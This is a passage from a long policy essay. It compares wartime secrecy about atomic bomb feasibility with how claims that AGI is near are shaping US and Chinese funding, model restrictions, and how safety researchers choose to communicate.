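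If Walker is right, the secret confused the Germans for less than a year, and publication might not have helped them. Soviet physicists had correctly assessed graphite as a moderator and published their finding in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany seems to have noticed, though a paper with Fermi's name on it would have been harder to miss.

A graphite reactor would also have needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, compared with one or two for a heavy-water reactor. Even with the right moderator, Germany would still have faced the other obstacles to a plutonium bomb. Withholding the figure may have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but Germany probably would not have built a bomb even if the figure had been published.

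### What Soviet readers noticed

In 1942 Georgii Flerov, a physicist who had been training as an air force engineer, noticed that work on fission had vanished from foreign journals. After failing to persuade colleagues to resume uranium research, he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

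Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, reports that Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer, also noticed the missing papers and asked Soviet agents in America, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was going on. In September 1941 an agent in London reported the British conclusion that a bomb could be ready in two years.

The silence was therefore an attention hazard. Soviet physicists already knew that a uranium bomb might be possible, and the gap in the journals suggested that a rival took the idea seriously. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. But the gap was informative only to people willing to believe that the Americans might be ahead, and Heisenberg's group was not.

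Stalin at first suspected that the spies' reports were disinformation meant to draw resources away from the war. On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence (1942), the wartime body he chaired, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

Flerov's inference at most contributed to that order. Shamberg writes that Flerov's letter to Stalin was not decisive and gives more weight to the spies. A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb also leaves open whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Flerov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the committee's representative for science, who joined another physicist that year in proposing a research centre, so Flerov's warning may have had some effect through Kaftanov.

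### Hiroshima as an announcement

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 told every government that an atomic bomb could work. Ord describes this as a single bit of information, a yes or a no, but it was worth a great deal because a state had to pay for a full attempt before it knew the answer. Suppose the attempt costs C, a bomb is worth V to the state, and the chance of success is p. The attempt is worth making if

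p × V > C.

If an attempt to build an atomic bomb has a one in ten chance of success, it is worth funding only if the bomb would be worth more than ten times what the attempt costs. When success is almost certain, the bomb only has to be worth more than the cost. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that such a weapon worked, which made success almost certain for any state that could afford the factories.

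Bostrom counts a demonstration like this as an idea hazard. The record suggests a distinction between an idea and proof that it works. *The New York Times* discussed huge fission explosions in April 1939, but most governments spent little for years afterward. Even in the Soviet Union, where spies had supplied far more than the idea, the main laboratory had only 74 employees in April 1944. Later that year its director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, that the state of uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory".

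On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee. The government, which had asked in 1942 whether a bomb was possible, now ordered one, along with the uranium mines and factories to make it. The Special Committee would have its own account at the State Bank and decide how much money and labour the project needed. No other organisation could interfere or ask for information without permission. Under the edict, Beria also had to organise more spying on atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

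Hiroshima was decisive for the Soviet commitment to building a bomb, but only partly because it proved that one was feasible. Stalin's spies had already told him about the American test of 16 July. According to Shamberg, it was the bomb's use in war that impressed him, because he expected the Americans to threaten him with it. Because of Soviet physicists' earlier judgments, he already had a laboratory and a research plan that he could expand.

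### The Smyth Report

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Henry Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project. General Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once they went home. With a published account, everyone would know what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further.

Smyth left out the method of compressing plutonium but described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production. He also revealed that carbon absorbs fewer neutrons than people had thought, the result Fermi had wanted to publish five years earlier. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped most countries. It helped the Soviet Union less, and mainly by confirming what its spies had said.

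One sentence in the first release mentioned reactor poisoning. A running reactor produces xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can shut the reactor down within hours. Officials had meant to keep this effect secret, so they removed the sentence from the second release. In a story that Ord takes from the historian Richard Rhodes, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion, which showed them that this detail, one among hundreds, was important.

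### When silence worked

| Information | What the Americans did | Who else learned it |
|---|---|---|
| How many neutrons fission releases | Delayed their papers for a few weeks in 1939 | The French group, which published |
| A reactor can make a new explosive, plutonium | Withheld Turner's paper in May 1940 | Germany in July 1940, Britain in early 1941, the Soviet Union through spies in 1943 |
| Graphite absorbs few neutrons | Withheld the measurement in 1940 | Soviet physicists in 1940, while Britain and Germany got it wrong |
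| An atomic bomb works | Kept the July 1945 test secret | Stalin through spies, then everyone after Hiroshima |

Keeping a result secret works best when few people know it. In 1940 Pegram only had to persuade Fermi's small group, while in 1939 Szilard needed competing laboratories in several countries to agree, and one refusal was enough to defeat his effort. Breit made it easier to get scientists to agree by promising them eventual credit.

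Secrecy also works only if the result is hard to repeat. Turner's idea required only reasoning from published physics, and Weizsäcker reached it within two months. The graphite measurement required unusually pure material, and two capable groups got it wrong.

Finally, silence can hide that a technology is feasible only until someone demonstrates it in public. Until August 1945, a government could doubt what its own physicists and spies said about the atomic bomb, as Stalin did. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, so the Americans could then keep only the details secret.

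Secrecy also kept information from people on the same side. The British dismissed graphite because of their own faulty measurement, until the Americans corrected them. In 1941 Briggs locked the British reports in his safe, where his own committee could not read them.

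## Are claims about AGI's feasibility moving government money and policy now?

The physicists who hid their fission results in 1940 feared that a rival would learn a bomb was feasible. The companies trying to build AGI openly say they expect to succeed, and investors have given them enormous sums. American officials have compared AI to the atomic bomb several times since 2024, but no public record shows the government paying for a full attempt at AGI. Instead, the government began to restrict the companies' most advanced models in 2026.

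### Three calls for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

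The recommendation specified neither a sum of money nor a date. It also left the goal unclear. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

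Two years later, Congress has not set up the programme, and the commission's call has had no visible effect on spending. Congress did order the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had separated uranium. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, his companions included a co-founder of OpenAI and the congressman who chairs the House panel that funds the laboratory. Wright said AI would change the world in the next several years, a much vaguer claim than that AGI is near. His department grew out of the Manhattan Project and owns its laboratories, so it had an institutional interest in the comparison.

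President Trump repeated the comparison that November in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order describes a race for dominance in AI but does not mention AGI. Under the order, the Department of Energy must combine its supercomputers, data and AI models into a platform for research on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, to the extent that Congress funds the work.

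By mid-2026 the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited bids for another $294 million, according to the think tank IFP. Most of this money came from its regular budget. Genesis has 26 goals, compared with the Manhattan Project's one, and they are largely drawn from work the laboratories were already doing. The Biden administration had planned a similar programme but never started it.

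For 2027, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that the department would also cut its Office of Science by $1.11 billion, so its science offices together would gain only $116 million. The House's spending bill gave the new office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget by $275 million.

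Claims about AGI had no visible effect on Genesis. The department had wanted to use AI in its laboratories under the previous president, and the race with China was used to justify the programme. Recent progress in AI probably helped, because the laboratories could see that existing models were already useful in research.

### Officials who said AGI was not near

The administration also heard the opposite judgment from its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected a bigger advance. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China.

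The judgment that AGI is far off fits the policy, because selling chips to a rival would then earn money and keep its companies dependent on American suppliers without much risk of giving it a decisive weapon. But the administration had already decided in July to allow sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip it had blocked in April. The advisers' scepticism therefore looks more like a justification for the policy than its cause, though it may have made the second, larger concession easier.

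### How to tell when AGI is a Manhattan Project away

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could know that a crash programme would work. They observed that if the United States had put 40% of its national income into nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on. Levin and Maas call the number of such parts the problem's "surface area". When the surface area is large enough, the field reaches a "runway", where a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years.

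The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of national income at their peaks. Levin and Maas calculated that the same share would have been $80 billion a year in 2020, and it would be about $125 billion now. They thought AI research had probably not yet reached the point where a project of that size could greatly speed up the development of AGI, mainly because nobody was behaving as if it had. No AI laboratory had a budget of several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion on research and could have paid for one. No government seemed to have started a secret programme either.

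They proposed six signals to watch. The table gives a rough reading of each today.

| Signal that a crash programme could work | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the problems that remain | Weak, since they still disagree on what AGI is |
| They can predict what more computing and data will achieve | Mixed |
| Progress depends on equipment more than on rare talent | Much stronger than in 2020 |
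| Several approaches can go forward at once | Stronger |
| Experiments give quick results | Strong in programming and mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
| Informed companies and states act as if AGI is near | Strong for companies, weak for states |

Company behaviour has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that training GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, had taken about $12 million of computing. In November 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, sold about $81 billion of shares in its IPO, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is as much as Levin and Maas had allowed for one year of a national crash programme. By their reasoning, investors would not put in that much unless somebody had made a convincing case.

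However, investors might be backing something less than AGI. They can profit from AI that writes software and answers questions even if AGI takes another thirty years. They can also be wrong, and Levin and Maas themselves cite DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as an attempt that started too early.

They warned that hiring twice as many researchers does not produce twice as many discoveries, but they did not discuss how AI changes the signal about talent. AI systems now do some of the research, and a company can run more copies of them by buying more computers. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but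 even half that increase in six months would be large.

It is still difficult to predict what funding will achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Nobody can guarantee a new algorithm by a certain date. But he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for finding one.

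Together, the signals suggest that AI research is much closer to a clear path to AGI than it was in 2020, and may already be on one. But nobody has published an equivalent of the MAUD report, with a list of the remaining steps, their costs and an expected completion date.

### What a government could add

Levin and Maas expected a crash programme to have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it out of private companies' reach. Companies have since raised those sums. IFP says they have invested more than $100 billion in new data centres for AI. A crash programme with ten times that would need more than $1 trillion, roughly the American defence budget. The $614 million of awards and invited bids for Genesis is about 0.5% of what a year of the Manhattan Project would cost at today's scale.

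Money is therefore probably the least useful thing a state could bring, but a state also has powers that companies lack. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might use it to direct most of the advanced chips to a single project, which would in effect stop everyone else from training the largest models. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

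Governments could also help protect AI models from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

A state-run project could also stop more easily than competing companies, which each fear that a rival will continue if they pause. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a central project agree in advance on the risks that would halt it, and give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training. But the government would have to be willing to stop, and if it created the project to beat China, it might be even less willing than a company.

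All of these steps would disrupt a very large industry, so a government would have little reason to take them unless it believed AGI was close. If officials ever propose them, judgments about AGI's feasibility could influence the decision more than they have influenced the budget.

### Restricting models that companies own

The United States paid for the atomic bomb, owned it and decided when to use it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of AI companies now make comparable decisions on their own when they release a model, and that the harm may come later, from people who misuse it. A government that did not pay for a model has to find another way to control it.

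In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may sell or send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

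Members of Congress want the government to have stronger powers over AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
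| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which would be too late if the most optimistic AGI forecasts are right.

Officials can test a finished model, so they can restrict it without forecasting AGI, just as the NSA could ask for a pause in cryptography research. But a limit on how fast capabilities may grow makes sense only if lawmakers expect future models to be much more dangerous than present ones.

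Warnings about AGI and superintelligence have probably contributed to the restrictions by making officials and legislators take each new model more seriously, but their share is hard to establish. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Any verdict on the June restrictions is provisional without the officials' recorded reasons.

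### What China has paid for

The American commission justified its AGI programme by the need to beat China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. That finding covered a range of technologies, so it is weak evidence about AGI. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence for an AGI race "threadbare".

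China's government has made AI a priority. In 2017 it set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to general AI and for precautions against its risks. In January 2025 state investors set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) fund for the AI industry. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life.

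The size of China's fund and the aims of its plan do not look like those of a crash programme for AGI. Even if China spent the whole fund in one year, it would spend only about a fifteenth as much as an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The plan mostly aims to spread the use of AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States should prepare for this kind of competition, a long effort to spread AI through the economy instead of a short race to a single invention.

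Western estimates of China's abilities have been wrong in both directions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which shocked investors who had thought China was further behind. But "neck and neck" greatly overstated China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

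Leads can also change quickly. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy ran the world's three fastest supercomputers. IFP reports that China has since taken the lead in conventional supercomputing, which is used mainly for scientific simulations, while American companies lead in the chips and data centres built for AI.

The commission's mistake resembles the one behind the missile gap. It had some evidence of what China could do and inferred that China had decided to race for AGI. A secret programme remains possible, but it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a laboratory.

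The two governments have also begun to discuss limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

### What experts expect in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. They reason that AI already speeds up AI research, so better models could help build still better ones in a runaway loop. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies believe models will keep improving predictably as they receive more data and computing power, and that this could lead to superintelligence in three to five years. Segal adds that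 other researchers are more sceptical, and that progress may need new breakthroughs.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, where it does very well, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on its capabilities.

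Company leaders have a good recent record of predicting AI progress, though optimism helps them attract investors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. People with the best records of predicting world events had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Expecting their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

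Todd's comparison counts against the White House advisers who concluded from one disappointing model in 2025 that talk of imminent AGI was wrong. It does not show that the company leaders are right about superintelligence. Eighteen months is a short period, and it is easier to forecast the next year of a steady trend than whether it will lead to something new. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he now says he too underestimated the pace.

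### RAND's advice to keep options open

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for a government that cannot tell which of these experts is right (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND advises the United States to spend money now on preserving "Freedom of Action", because the best policy depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
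| Is AI close to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and very advanced AI coexist stably? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion could restrain development |
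| Could one country gain a decisive lead? | Going alone may make sense, if the United States can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a state suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can continue while others hold back |

Most of these are also feasibility judgments, but about whether people can control AI or live with it. Physicists answered the main question about the bomb by measuring uranium. No comparable experiment can show in advance whether China would keep an agreement, so waiting for certainty is a poor plan.

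RAND's researchers want the government to pay for AI safety research, better knowledge of AI programmes at home and abroad, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans. This resembles the staged funding of 1941, when American officials paid for trials before committing to factories. But those trials brought the government closer to building the weapon, while much of RAND's list would help it slow down or cope with AI that others build.

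In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also warn against an all-out race. They argue that the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, and they propose making the United States more resilient so that it has less to fear from coming second for a while.

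Clark thinks current American policy mostly speeds up AI development and spends almost nothing on ways to slow it. He co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies speeding it up, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem to hold back the industry, although his company might benefit from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The bills in Congress would pay for some of the testing RAND recommends, but nothing in the public record connects them to RAND's strategy.

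## How should safety researchers speak about whether AGI is feasible?

Safety researchers who warn that AGI may arrive soon usually want governments to regulate it and to pay for research on controlling it. But an official who hears the warning may conclude that their country must build AGI before a rival does.

There is some evidence of both reactions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many leading researchers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded within two weeks by proposing steps towards global governance of AI. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use the race with China as a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government that the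 Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

The US government has not publicly paid for a full attempt at AGI, so the fear that warnings will start a state race is still a forecast. People who take this fear seriously disagree about what safety researchers should say instead.

### Give a date and a probability

The case for plain estimates is that officials can plan around them and check them later, which nobody can do with a claim like "AGI is coming soon". If safety researchers give no dates, officials will still hear dates from company leaders, who have products to sell. Researchers can also estimate what a policy would change. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that forecasts of how particular measures would lower the chance of catastrophe can make people less fatalistic.

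But expert estimates are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Answers also change substantially with the wording of the question. Experts disagree with each other too. When a 2025 survey asked how likely AI was to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, which it did in September 2026, a quarter of experts said 81% and another quarter said only 30%.

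Forecasters with good records have underestimated AI progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which such forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Researchers who publish a probability should therefore publish their earlier ones too, so that readers can see how much their estimates have changed.

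A nearer date may also do less to win public support than researchers hope. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts saying that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people wanted. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because it seemed the most credible.

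The experiment took place in March 2024, when AI was much weaker, and its questions were about jobs, so it is weak evidence of how governments would react to a forecast of AGI. The main objection to publishing dates is the effect they could have on governments and investors. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI's power to transform society creates pressure to get there first, and a confident near date would add to that pressure. Publishing estimates is probably still better, because companies already announce dates and officials need to hear the uncertainty as well. This is a judgment, since none of these studies measured whether a forecast speeds up a race.

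### Talk about the danger instead

Some researchers would rather say little about what AI will be able to do and more about what could go wrong. They want to give officials a reason to regulate AGI without making it seem more worth pursuing.

An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) offers some support. The researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced support for more military AI spending by 27%. The third gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, and it had little effect. The effect may therefore depend on the speaker or the wording.

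Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. According to the abstract reprinted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which was much greater throughout.

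Concern does not necessarily lead to action, however. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Experts are also hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings about AI risk did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs.

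The larger difficulty is that researchers cannot explain why AGI might be catastrophic without saying that it would be powerful. Frisch and Peierls similarly warned that an atomic bomb would kill large numbers of civilians in the same memorandum that explained how to build one. Companies also advertise their progress, so researchers who keep quiet about it hide very little. Researchers can still withhold the details of a dangerous technique, but that is a separate decision from whether to say that AGI is feasible.

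### Check that there is a race

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, drew a warning from two people who had wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian state. Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared a German one. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s because secret estimates had convinced him that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Belfield worries that safety researchers will one day call for a crash AGI programme to beat a Chinese one that does not exist. He advises them to be highly confident that a rival has such a programme before they advocate one.

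Belfield also makes two counterfactual claims that look exaggerated. The first is that scientists' advocacy and work brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade. The bomb might have taken that much longer if nearly all the leading physicists had refused to take part. But Einstein's letter did not cause the decision to go beyond studies, and without the MAUD report the United States would probably have expanded its programme some months later. The second is that experts' belief in a missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. Atlas already had top priority three years before the Gaither report, so the scare mainly made the missile force larger and sped up its deployment.

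The advice would also have been hard to follow in 1941. Britain and the United States had both expanded their projects before the German army gave up its own in February 1942. Even a well-placed spy in autumn 1941 could have reported only a small German programme whose future was undecided. Good intelligence could have mattered more later. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and Belfield notes that no other scientist resigned for that reason.

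Some scientists did not need a particular rival to believe in a race. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes the British physicist James Chadwick, who recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable" because "some country" would act on the same ideas. Since he was not thinking only of Germany, reassuring news about the Germans would not have removed his reason for expecting a bomb.

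Belfield's rule holds despite these objections because it does not depend on how many years were lost to the mistakes. It may matter even more for AGI, because falsely claiming that a race is under way can help to start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

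Safety researchers also face a political temptation to mention China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government with its own AGI project should have a separate body judge rivals' progress, because the builders would have a motive to exaggerate that progress.

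The best objection to Belfield's rule is that a rival might hide its programme until it is too late to respond. But the rule still lets people look for evidence and say that they don't know.

### How voters respond to the China argument

American voters seem less moved by the race than politicians assume, though the polls appear to conflict:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The threat of Chinese leadership softened support for limits |
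| Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2,702 registered voters | A majority preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead |
| Pew Research Center (2026) | 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called being the AI leader important |
| AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 1,007 likely voters | Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight question wordings |

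RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China. This is compatible with the other results, since people can value a lead and still prefer regulation when a pollster makes them choose. The AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI safety, so its questions deserve some suspicion, but a 19-point range is a useful measure of how much wording matters.

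Evidence from other countries is similar. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory packages with varying features. On average, people favoured safety over innovation. The estimate for China pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

### Stop calling it inevitable

Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong belief that AI will inevitably transform humanity from a weaker belief that it probably will. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took the strong view, arguing that the outcome was more certain than the technical route to it. A decade later, he added that people would do anything to be first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weaker view, which depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. The strong belief can reinforce itself, because people who are sure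 somebody will build AGI have a reason to race for it.

Other critics think the idea of AGI serves its promoters. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines "deep hype" as promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, which lets the promises keep attracting investment. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and present themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI should not set the direction of the field because the concept is so contested.

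Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They write that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed, and Stargate, an AI infrastructure project that company leaders announced with Trump in January 2025. At that announcement, the head of SoftBank said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". This shows what promoters said about AGI, but not that the government would have acted differently without their promises.

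The history of the atomic bomb gives safety researchers a reason to stop calling AGI "inevitable". Chadwick was sure that some country would build a bomb, yet Germany and Japan never committed to building one, and no country besides the United States tested one until 1949.

However, some critics go on to dismiss the technology, and their case for this is much weaker. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs that predict words from other words, a description that would not have led anyone to expect AI's recent results in mathematics. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks the people who expect it are right about the direction of progress. The length of software tasks that the best systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. Some forecasts are also specific enough to check. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo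 wrote a scenario for AI up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well.

### Talk about institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more attention to what happens after an AI system becomes capable. Their example, in a November 2026 essay, is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as only one of many defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

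This approach gives states no defined endpoint to race towards. It may also avoid some harmful remedies. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make society less resilient by concentrating corporate and government power.

Researchers who talk about institutions instead of feasibility still have to judge feasibility, because expecting institutions to adapt in time means forecasting how fast AI will change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they underestimate how different superintelligent AI would be. If AI automated most AI research within two years, reforms that take ten years would come too late. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this possibility by having AI agents do open-ended AI research. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents'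 papers, and the team plans to repeat the trials as models improve.

Governments have also been reluctant to pay for resilience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* acknowledges. Many resilience measures would be worth having whether or not AGI arrives soon, so researchers can recommend them alongside an estimate of when it might arrive.

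### Can nuclear history guide the choice?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The main objections to doing this are:

- AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon is a weapon.
- Inspectors can find and count nuclear materials more easily than software.
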